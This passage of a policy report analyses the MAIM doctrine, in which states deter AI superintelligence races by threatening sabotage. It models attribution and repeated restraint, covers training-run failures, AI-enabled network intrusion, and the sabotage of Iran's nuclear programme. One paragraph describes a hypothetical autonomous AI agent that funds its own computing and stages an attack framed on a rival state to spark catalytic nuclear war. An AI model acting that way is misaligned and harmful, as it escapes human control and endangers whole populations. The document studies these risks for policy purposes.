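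David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay, doubts that sabotage could come close to that, and had not yet seen even missile strikes halt AI development in a wargame. Rivals would have to threaten something beyond the project to deter a determined state. In the example, if the state also expects to lose 20 in other ways whenever the sabotage succeeds, racing is worth −13 and the state stops. But this changes MAIM from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment, which Abecassis notes strategists usually consider more escalatory.

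A related critique, called the "jackpot jinx", appeared the day after the proposal. It treats the payoff from superintelligence as potentially infinite, so racing always beats restraint, and attacking a rival's project becomes more attractive than cooperating. Taken literally, this argument is too broad, because any chance of an infinite prize would outweigh any finite loss, and no threat could ever work, even a nuclear one. If the prize is very large but finite, the argument becomes the same as Abecassis's objection.

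Would fear of catastrophe do what the threat of sabotage can't? Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a formal reason to doubt it. Two states race to deploy AI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I* and goes safely with probability *π*, and if it goes wrong both states suffer a catastrophe worth *D*. If the loser of the race gets nothing, then:

- the state that deploys first expects *πV − (1 − π)D − I*;
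- the state that waits expects *−(1 − π)D*.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so a state prefers to go first whenever *V* is greater than *I/π*, however large *D* is. But in a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives. If *π* is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, the prize must exceed *(I + (1 − π)D)/π* for a strike to make sense. With *I* = 1 and *π* = 0.5, a state enters the AI race for any prize above 2. It launches a nuclear strike only for a prize above 102 if *D* is 100, and above 1,002 if *D* is 1,000.

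Sabotage could in principle deter a state from racing where the threat of shared catastrophe fails, because sabotage harms only the racer. Tan finds that a private penalty for unsafe deployment does restrain the race. The RAND objection is that the penalty isn't really private, since a state that halts suffers much the same loss. If so, sabotage fails for the same reason as shared catastrophe, because a loss that a state suffers whether it races or halts can't influence its choice.

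There are two good answers to this. First, a state that halts keeps its chips, its researchers and its ordinary AI services, all of which an attack might damage. According to IAPS, attackers might also plant hidden flaws in a model, or merely claim that they had, and its owner then couldn't trust it with military work. The second and more important answer is that halting may persuade the rival to halt too, which *Against racing to AGI* presents as the main benefit of mutual deterrence. If a rival's restraint is worth 10 to the state in the example, halting yields 10 and racing yields 5.

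Tan's result assumes that the rival will race regardless. Tan acknowledges an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the feared catastrophe outweighs the advantage of going first. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether one state's halting leads its rival to halt. A state that sabotaged its rival while racing ahead itself would give the rival no reason to halt, and Delaney expects that combination to provoke American escalation.

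### What the defenders reply

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race itself. Rivals would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed a doctrine, and poor intelligence or sudden breakthroughs could lead to rash attacks in any AI race. A state with a weak AI programme, like Russia, might even prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' work.

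They next claim that MAIM channels this impulse. Its announced escalation ladders and inspections are meant to replace what they call "unstructured preemption", and could help even if a rival refused to stop. If other states reserve their worst threats for an intelligence recursion, the rival has a reason to choose slower and safer methods. If it instead hardens its datacentres and rejects every offer to talk, its intentions become clear.

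Finally, they object to critics who judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, because a threat of sabotage depends on neither retaliation nor attribution.

The first reply is right that critics should measure MAIM against an unregulated race, which would probably involve sabotage as well. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when the stakes are low. This supports their case that MAIM did not create the problem, but it also suggests that much hostile activity would continue under MAIM, whatever the red lines were.

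The claim about channelling is harder to assess. Hendrycks and Khoja want international norms to become more accepting of attempts to disrupt superintelligence projects, and they want states not to harden those projects too drastically. Both changes would make justified sabotage easier, but they could do the same for other sabotage. The boundary between the two is already blurred. In an exchange below an article by two critics, a defender of the proposal suggested that stealing a rival's model is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. If so, ordinary industrial espionage could count as enforcement. This report returns later to whether clear red lines could keep the justified cases separate.

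### What restrains a saboteur whom nobody can identify?

The argument about attribution concerns a state deciding whether to race. A state deciding whether to commit sabotage has much more reason to care about being identified. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a victim might deter maiming attacks by threatening retaliation. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which contains a warning much like the generals' warning about destructive cyberattacks. The victim can carry out such a threat only if it can identify the attacker. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND commentary's three authors, divides the ways of discouraging an attack on AI projects into blocking it, punishing it and rewarding restraint. In their summary of Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the editors observe that covert attacks undermine punishment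 in particular.

So attribution may be unnecessary for frightening a state out of racing and still be necessary for protecting everyone else. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows what happens without it. Let *p* be the chance that an act of sabotage works and *B* the benefit if it does. Let *q* be the chance that the victim identifies the culprit. An identified saboteur pays a one-off penalty *R*, such as sanctions or a cyberattack in return, and also faces a chance *e* of a war that would cost it *W*. Sabotage pays if

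*pB > q(R + eW)*.

Suppose that *p* = 0.5, *B* = 10, *q* = 0.2, *R* = 5 and *W* = 1,000. The expected benefit is 5 and the expected loss is 1 + 200*e*, so sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of war after discovery is below 2 per cent. War would do 100 times as much harm as successful sabotage would do good, but the prospect of it deters leaders only if they think its chance is above 2 per cent.

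This illustrates Snyder's mechanism. If a more stable nuclear balance reduces *e* from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls from 7 to 3 and sabotage becomes worthwhile, even though war would be just as terrible.

Damaging a harmless project, such as a datacentre that runs consumer services, would still help a commercial or military rival a little, so let *B* be 3. The table gives the highest chance of war at which sabotage would still be worthwhile.

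| Chance of identification (*q*) | Dangerous project (*B* = 10) | Harmless project (*B* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 2% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 0.5% | never pays |
| 100% | never pays | never pays |

When the victim has an even chance of identifying the culprit, harmless projects are safe and dangerous ones are still at some risk, which is roughly what MAIM's defenders want. As *q* falls towards zero, the right-hand side of the inequality also approaches zero, and any benefit justifies an attack. A saboteur would still have practical reasons to hold back, since an operation costs money and may use up a secret software flaw that the attacker would rather save. Mueller also notes that China might prefer to let the Americans win the race and then copy their work, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. But none of these reasons depends on whether the target is dangerous.

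More tolerant norms would have a similar effect. If *R* drops from 5 to 0 while *q* stays at 20 per cent, the highest acceptable chance of war rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent for the dangerous project, but triples from 0.25 to 0.75 per cent for the harmless one. The defenders would presumably want other states to tolerate only attacks on dangerous projects, which would require those states to know who had attacked and agree on what the project was for.

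Sabotage of harmless projects would also weaken MAIM's main threat. Lonergan stresses Schelling's condition that, for deterrence to work, a state must believe it will escape punishment if it complies. If rivals sabotage 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 10 per cent of harmless ones, a government has a strong reason to keep its project harmless. If they sabotage 80 per cent of harmless ones instead, it has very little reason not to build a dangerous one and defend it. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a threat can work without attribution, but only if saboteurs choose their targets carefully, and attribution is one of the main things that would make them do so.

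In the model, two common criticisms of MAIM are also in tension. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Mazarr, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. Other critics expect endless low-level sabotage. But if leaders believe they are on a hair trigger, their estimate of *e* is high and they should sabotage less. The two dangers can occur together if leaders underestimate the risk. A government that puts the chance of war at 1 per cent expects to gain 2 from an attack on the dangerous project, but if the true chance is 5 per cent, it should expect to lose 6.

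### Restraint between rivals who expect to meet again

A model of a single decision leaves out that a rival can respond in kind next year, which often restrains governments. Suppose, again as an illustration, that in every round each state decides whether to sabotage the other. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, it gains 3 and the other loses 6. If both do, each loses 3. Each round is a prisoner's dilemma, because whatever the other does, a state does better by sabotaging, and so both lose 3 when they could have had 0.

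With repeated rounds, restraint can survive if discovery has lasting consequences. Say that both states hold back until one discovers that the other has cheated, after which they sabotage each other forever. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the weight that a state gives to the next round relative to the present one. Cheating once brings 3 now. With probability *q* the victim finds out, and the cheat then loses 3 in every later round, which is worth 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. Restraint holds if

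*3 ≤ q × 3δ/(1 − δ)*, which simplifies to *δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)*.

If discovery is certain, the states have to value the next round at least half as much as this one. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, they have to value it at least 0.83 times as much, and at 5 per cent, at least 0.95 times as much. If there is no chance of discovery, no amount of patience is enough.

The discount factor also includes the chance that there will be a next round. If a state expects to win or lose the race for good within a few rounds, later punishment matters little to it. Suppose that states are otherwise perfectly patient and the chance of discovery is 20 per cent. Restraint holds if the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in each round (*δ* = 0.9), but if that chance is 25 per cent, restraint holds only if the chance of discovery rises to at least a third. If both sides know which round is the last,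 neither has a reason to hold back in that round. Restraint in the round before then earns no reward, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

The temptation to sabotage probably grows as well, because stopping a rival just before it succeeds is worth far more than slowing it down years earlier. If the gain from sabotaging alone rises from 3 to 12 while everything else stays the same, the required discount factor rises from 0.83 to 0.95, so the states would need more patience when they have less future ahead of them.

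How serious this is depends on whether anyone can win the race permanently. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no one gains permanent control at a single moment. Rivals who believed that would expect to keep dealing with each other, so they would have more reason to hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could produce superintelligence in months to years. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, which also suggests that few rounds are left.

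The time remaining matters relative to how quickly victims discover sabotage. Two years is long if they usually find out within a month, but very short if they take eighteen months. The model also assumes that victims never make a mistake. Under a rule of permanent retaliation, one accident that a government misread as sabotage would end restraint for good.

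## Could a state tell covert sabotage of its AI project from an ordinary failure?

A government could easily mistake an accident for sabotage, because large training runs often go wrong without any interference. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) work together for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers that make up an AI model. The chips have to stay synchronised, so one faulty part can stop them all.

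### How often training fails without an enemy

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a run on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days. Engineers had planned 47 of those stops, mostly for maintenance and updates. The other 419 were unexpected, roughly one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and 54 of them to software bugs.

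Bigger clusters fail more often. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large GPU clusters, cites an estimate that with 100,000 GPUs, the first network link failure would probably stop a job within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average.

Most of these failures are obvious and easy to fix. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and the run still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training. Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error, is harder to notice. Meta blamed six of its stops on this, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

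Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted incidents over three months at the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In more than a tenth of them, the training job hung, slowed down or drifted off course without a clear sign of the cause. The same symptom could have different causes. Of 62 memory errors in the company's largest jobs over one month, 41 came from the engineers' own code and 21 from the infrastructure. In one case of silent corruption, staff needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. Engineers also keep changing the code during a run, so when a job fails just after an update, they can't immediately tell whether the update or a machine caused the failure.

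### How much cover this gives a saboteur

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the outcomes of training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, and that this provides "cover to many cyberattacks". The failure counts only partly support this argument.

A saboteur who relies on crashes has to choose between staying hidden and doing much harm. As a rough illustration, suppose a saboteur had added 21 stops, or 5 per cent, to Meta's 419 unexpected ones. If failures were independent, chance alone would often move the total by that much, so nobody would notice. But all the stops together took up less than a tenth of Meta's training time, so 21 more would have taken up less than half a per cent. Doubling the number of stops would do real harm, but engineers would probably notice within days.

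Sabotage is easier to hide when a model finishes training but performs worse than expected, and none of these counts include that kind of failure. Developers forecast a large model's performance from smaller ones. If the large model falls short, the cause could be poor data, a bad design choice, or an error in the forecast.

Developers have some ways to check. Wan and colleagues describe engineers repeating several training steps after a restart and confirming that the results match the original exactly. This suggests that training is less unpredictable than the proposal implies, at least at a well-run company, and a mismatch could expose interference with the original calculation. But a flaw in the data or code would produce the same result both times, so this check would miss it. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes a way to flag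 harmful changes to a model as they happen, but its experiments used small models on a single GPU.

### What should a government conclude from a bad result?

The answer depends heavily on how much sabotage the government already expects. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that rivals sabotage 5 per cent of a country's training runs. A sabotaged run produces an unexplained shortfall 60 per cent of the time, and ordinary faults produce one in 20 per cent of the other runs. Out of 1,000 runs, rivals sabotage 50, of which 30 fall short. Of the remaining 950, 190 fall short. The probability that a given shortfall is due to a sabotaged run is therefore

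*30 / (30 + 190) = 14 per cent.*

Now suppose that rivals have openly declared their readiness to sabotage, and the government raises its initial estimate of the chance of sabotage from 5 to 30 per cent. It then expects 180 shortfalls from sabotaged runs and 140 from the rest, so the probability that the failed run was sabotaged rises to 56 per cent, even though the evidence from that run is the same.

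An investigation would help, but only to a limited extent. Suppose investigators find signs of an intrusion in half of the sabotaged runs and misleading signs of one in 5 per cent of the others.

| What the government knows | Sabotage expected in 5% of runs | Sabotage expected in 30% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained shortfall only | 14% | 56% |
| Investigators find signs of intrusion | 61% | 93% |
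| Investigators find nothing | 8% | 40% |

A government that expects a lot of sabotage still puts the probability of sabotage at 40 per cent after an investigation finds no evidence of it, compared with 14 per cent before any investigation for a government that expects less.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that each side's readiness to maim the other's AI projects must be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads such an attack and escalates needlessly. This is plausible when the victim already knows it has been attacked. If American officials know that China sabotages dangerous AI projects, they are less likely to mistake a cyberattack on a datacentre for the start of a war. But the same knowledge also makes them more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

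That mistake could have serious consequences. Suppose a government retaliates whenever it thinks sabotage is more likely than not. If it correctly expects sabotage in 5 per cent of runs, it never retaliates over a shortfall alone, and misses 30 real cases. If it expects 30 per cent but the true figure is still 5 per cent, because the rivals' declaration was only a threat, it retaliates over all 220 shortfalls, 190 of which were not caused by sabotage.

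A defender of mutual assured AI malfunction could answer that sabotage would be rare if the threat of it worked, and that rivals who respect red lines would leave harmless projects alone. A government that believed this would assign a low probability to sabotage when a project failed. But it would have to trust its rival's restraint, and it would have most reason to suspect sabotage when a project close to the red line failed, which is when mistaken retaliation would be most dangerous.

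### Sabotage that works by misleading

Hidden interference can also discourage a project without damaging it, by making its owners think they are failing. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) presents a formal model of this in which State A wants State B to abandon a project.

State B doesn't know its true chance of success, *b*. It sees only an indicator, such as test results, which equals *b* if nobody interferes. A hidden attack divides the indicator by 1 + *γ* and does no physical damage. State A may be skilled enough to attack easily, or it may find attacks too difficult to be worthwhile. State B can't tell which, and assigns probability *p* to the second possibility. State A also threatens sanctions that will cost State B an amount *S* if it continues its project. Success would be worth *V* to State B.

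State B knows that its indicator may be false and corrects for this by estimating its chance of success as *θ*[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 + *γ*)] when the indicator reads *θ*. The state gives up if that chance multiplied by *V* is less than *S*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *S* is 20, and an attack halves the indicator (*γ* = 1). If hidden attacks were impossible, State B would give up whenever its true chance was below 20 per cent. The table shows how the possibility of attack changes this.

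| State B's belief that A won't attack (*p*) | If A attacks, B gives up when *b* is below | If A doesn't attack, B gives up when *b* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% | 18% |
| 50% | 27% | 13% |
| 10% | 21% | 11% |
| Almost 0 | 20% | 10% |

When State B barely suspects sabotage, an attack leads it to drop projects with as much as a 36 per cent chance of success. When State B fully expects an attack, the attack achieves no more than sanctions alone would in a world without sabotage. Yet State A may still have to keep attacking, because State B would otherwise read an undistorted indicator too optimistically and continue projects with as little as a 10 per cent chance of success. Vićić and colleagues call the distortions in this case "endemic but ineffective and costly".

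As a simplification, State B in the model never treats a poor indicator as evidence of an attack, unlike the government in the earlier illustration. If every value of *b* were equally likely beforehand, letting State B do so would lower the figure in the first row from 36 per cent to about 34 per cent, so the main result still holds.

The historical evidence for the model is suggestive at best. Iran dismissed nuclear scientists over unexplained failures before it learned that the Stuxnet cyberattack had caused them, but it quickly suspected sabotage after a fire in 2020 and a blackout in 2021. North Korea's leader reportedly ordered an inquiry into American sabotage after a series of failed missile tests, and honoured the scientists instead of punishing them. But Iran's later suspicions may well have been correct, and experts disagree about whether the United States ever seriously tried to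 sabotage the North Korean missiles.

MAIM would put states near the bottom of the table, because it requires them to make their readiness to sabotage known. A developer with poor results would then tend to blame its rivals and carry on. This doesn't refute the argument that a project's owners can be deterred without knowing who might attack them, since real damage lowers the project's actual chance of success and expecting such damage is still discouraging. But sabotage that merely makes a project look hopeless would lose most of its effect once everyone expected sabotage.

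### Rivals can't see each other's progress clearly either

A would-be saboteur also has to judge a project from the outside. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that the United States and China can't do this reliably. They can count each other's chips and datacentres, but progress also depends on algorithms and training methods, which are much harder to observe. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The model had cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, that at least a dozen American developers work on frontier models, and that states might spread false information to make their own progress look slower.

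In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles chips for a nationwide cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and prepares to sabotage it. Missing a real breakthrough would be far worse for a state than a false alarm, so a government in doubt has a reason to attack. Each side knows that the other may reason this way, which gives it a further reason to attack first.

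Covert sabotage can also leave the attacker unsure whether it worked, a problem that Arnold doesn't discuss. If a rival's project goes quiet after an attack, the project may have failed, or its owners may have paused it or hidden it better. An attacker that can't tell which may try again.

The defenders' reply that poor intelligence is a danger in any AI race applies here too. A treaty would face the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because each side would fear the other's secret work if nobody could verify compliance.

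This reply is correct about how often governments would be wrong, but their mistakes could have different consequences under MAIM. A government that overestimates its rival in an ordinary race will probably spend more and hurry. Under MAIM, it would also have cyberattacks ready to use against the rival's AI project and a public justification for using them. Arnold accepts MAIM as a starting point and wants states to track more indicators and agree on clear thresholds for action.

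### AI is making intrusion cheaper

How much sabotage a government should expect also depends on how many others could get into its networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December that AI can now do much of the work of breaking in without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

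The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion. One important Windows defence was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A router error let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to make harder to access, though the models still had no login details. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services.

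The absence of defenders in the simulated network matters most for covert sabotage, which has to go unnoticed for as long as it continues. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stressed that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, though Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. An intruder in an AI developer's network would still have to understand the project well enough to harm it without leaving an obvious cause. The test therefore shows that breaking in has become cheap, but it doesn't show that spoiling a training run unnoticed has become cheap too.

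Even so, governments have less reason for restraint when intrusion costs less, and less need to save a secret software flaw if AI can find another way in for a few hundred dollars. Cheaper intrusion also adds suspects, because weaker states and private groups could attempt operations that once required a skilled team. Defenders can also use AI to find intruders and diagnose ordinary faults, and AISI's test did not measure whether attackers or defenders gain more.

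### Blaming the wrong state

A government that knows it has been attacked still has to find out who did it. On 27 November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, announced disruption to some of its online services, and it later confirmed that a cyberattack was the cause. By 30 November the prime minister had told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but the government had not disclosed who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Officials could rule out an accident within days because the outage was obvious, whereas a disappointing AI model would give them much less evidence.

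Uncertainty about who was responsible compounds uncertainty about whether sabotage occurred. In the earlier illustration, a government that expected frequent sabotage put its probability at 56 per cent after a shortfall. If American officials also thought that China would be behind 70 per cent of such sabotage, the probability that China had damaged this project would be only 39 per cent.

Some of the remaining suspects might want China to take the blame. Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war between two nuclear states that a third party deliberately sets off. They have usually imagined the third party as a smaller nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, adds an AI agent that earns the money for its own computing and runs without human involvement. If two nuclear rivals began to restrict the computing the agent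 depended on, it might attack one of them and make the other look responsible. Even if the victim detected the agent, its leaders might believe during a crisis that their rival controlled it. Panda thinks such agents are probably getting closer, but presents the scenario as a possibility that deserves study and does not estimate its likelihood.

Sabotage by a human third party requires fewer assumptions. Russia, for example, could gain twice from damaging an American project if the United States blamed China. The damage would slow one of the two leading countries directly, and might provoke the United States into slowing China in return. But if Russia were exposed, both countries could turn against it.

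American and Chinese officials who took this possibility seriously would have good reason to wait for strong evidence before retaliating. Waiting would prevent some mistakes, but it would also make it easier for either country to deny sabotage it had committed.

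## What did sabotage of nuclear programmes achieve, and did it stay covert?

The closest precedent for MAIM is the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States and Israel have carried out since about 2007. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, liken covert attacks on AI projects to Stuxnet, a computer worm that broke Iranian centrifuges. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared AI preemption to the American campaign against Iran, which by then included open bombing.

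The main target was uranium enrichment, in which centrifuges spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate uranium-235, the rare form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need uranium containing about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and bombs need about 90 per cent. The early stages of enrichment take most of the effort, so a country that has reached 60 per cent is close to producing bomb-grade uranium.

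### Stuxnet

According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), President George W. Bush disliked his two options, which were to support an Israeli air strike on Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, or to continue with diplomacy that might not reassure Israel. He reportedly asked for a third option, and the US military's Strategic Command suggested a cyberattack, which American and Israeli agencies then spent years preparing. Natanz's control systems had no internet connection, so an employee probably carried the worm used in the attack into the plant on a removable drive without knowing it.

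*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how the Stuxnet worm worked. The centrifuges' normal setting was about 1,064 hertz. For 15 minutes the worm drove them towards 1,410 hertz, close to the speed at which the aluminium rotors fly apart. It did nothing for the next 27 days or so, then slowed them towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes and restored the normal speed. After another 27 days the cycle began again. The worm also shut off the alarms and showed the operators normal readings it had recorded earlier.

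Iran removed about 1,000 of the centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant, out of a peak of 8,692, in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, said that up to 10 per cent of these centrifuges could break in an ordinary year, or about 870 at the plant's peak. If the Stuxnet worm was responsible for the removals, it added roughly a year's normal breakage within a few months. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not rule out a badly made batch of centrifuges. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment the worm targeted.

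The New York Times reporter David Sanger later gave a similar number but a different date. In a passage quoted in the German article *Olympische Spiele*, he wrote that the last attack, a few weeks after the worm became public, disabled nearly 1,000 of 5,000 spinning centrifuges. That would be the summer of 2010, months after inspectors had recorded the removals. The damage amounts to 12 per cent of the centrifuges Iran had installed, or 20 per cent of those it was running.

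Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed at the higher rate for months, although the enrichment plant was still well below its designed capacity and was using more raw material per kilogram produced. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

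Estimates of Stuxnet's effect on Iran's nuclear programme range from a two-year delay to a net benefit for Iran. Sanger reported that the Obama administration's internal estimate was a delay of a year and a half to two years. Jon Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, wrote that the worm caused "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself" (quoted by Cato). Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of serious damage inconclusive and suggested that Stuxnet may on balance have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), her reason was that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed.

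The stockpile grew tenfold, but it might have grown faster still without the worm, so the growth alone doesn't settle this. Even so, a two-year setback should be visible in the output figures, and it is hard to find. Lindsay's assessment seems closest to the evidence.

Lindsay also explained why the damage was so limited. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange with the Oxford scholar Lucas Kello, he noted that the Bush administration had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's programme, in addition to what US intelligence agencies had already spent on skills and equipment. Yet the worm only made enrichment less efficient. Its designers seem to have worried about getting caught, so they had to break machines slowly enough for the losses to look like bad luck. A saboteur of AI training runs would face much the same trade-off between staying hidden and doing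 damage.

Stuxnet stayed hidden for about three years. It then spread far beyond Natanz, and a security company in Belarus announced its discovery in July 2010. In June 2012, Sanger attributed it to the United States and Israel based on interviews with officials, though neither government has formally admitted responsibility.

Iran first played down the damage. President Ahmadinejad conceded problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges". In February 2010, while the plant was still recovering, Iran also began enriching to 20 per cent for the first time. It later launched cyberattacks of its own, against companies that had played no part in the sabotage of Natanz. In August 2012 hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and others spent months flooding American banks' websites with traffic.

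### Killings and explosions

Four Iranian scientists, one of whom helped to run Natanz, died in bombings and shootings in Tehran between January 2010 and January 2012. Israel was reportedly behind several of the killings, according to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, but has not acknowledged them. The effect of the killings on the programme is even harder to measure than Stuxnet's. Killing an expert removes knowledge and may frighten colleagues into leaving, but inspectors cannot count these losses. Iran's stock of uranium grew throughout this period.

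For some time Iran barely retaliated. RealClearWorld's *The Risks of Covert Warfare Between Israel & Iran* (2011) suggests that Iranian leaders suspected the attacks were meant to provoke a response that would justify open war. This is plausible, although the restraint didn't last. In February 2012 a bomb in Delhi wounded the wife of an Israeli diplomat, and police in Georgia and Thailand uncovered similar plots. Israel blamed Iran.

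Negotiation shrank Iran's nuclear programme far more than sabotage did. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran gave up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, removed roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges and agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent. The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year.

The sabotage then became more violent. On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. An Iranian official admitted that the damage could slow centrifuge development in the medium term, and Iran began building a replacement inside a nearby mountain. On 27 November attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's former weapons programme. Within a week Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government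 to enrich uranium to 20 per cent and give inspectors less access.

On 11 April 2021 a remotely detonated bomb destroyed the independent power supply at Natanz, and the blackout damaged thousands of centrifuges. Talks on reviving the 2015 agreement had begun in Vienna days earlier, and Zetter thought the timing looked like a message to the governments taking part. Intelligence officials told the New York Times that production would take at least nine months to recover. Two days after the attack, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent for the first time, and it reached that level within the week.

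The 2021 attack may have deprived Iran of nine months of output at one plant, and Iran responded by taking its biggest step yet towards weapons-grade uranium. It might have taken that step anyway to gain leverage in the Vienna talks. But if Iran ended up closer to a bomb, the attack can't have slowed the programme by much.

The secrecy had also worn thin by then, since the head of Iran's nuclear agency spoke of sabotage on the day of the blackout.

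### Open attack

By October 2023 Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review. This seemed to protect Iran at first. The article finds that fear of Iran's next nuclear step probably softened the American response to attacks by Iranian proxies in the months after Hamas attacked Israel. For the first time, Iranian officials also openly threatened to build a bomb if an enemy crossed certain lines.

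Iran's position got much worse in 2024. Israel crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to retaliate, and two direct exchanges of fire with Israel exposed the limits of Iran's missiles and air defences. The article argues that Iranian leaders then saw the nuclear programme as a weakness to protect instead of an asset to show off, and that the programme eventually drew an attack.

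Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew to be running. American officials estimated that they delayed Iran's programme by about two years, while a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months. The delay depends largely on what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, and Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026) says the agency and Western powers believed most of it had survived.

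Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar and then shut out the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors. According to Tabnak's text of the agency's November 2026 report, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July 2025, the two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in September, and Iran declared that agreement over in November.

Iran declared a fourth enrichment site, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day and prevented the visit. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper, reports that seventeen months later the International Atomic Energy Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

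The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of talks between Washington and Tehran, and hit more nuclear sites in the war that followed. Nobody can reliably estimate the further delay while inspectors can't get in. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that by November inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, and that the agency could not rule out that nuclear material had been diverted. Before June 2025, inspectors had carried out inspections almost daily.

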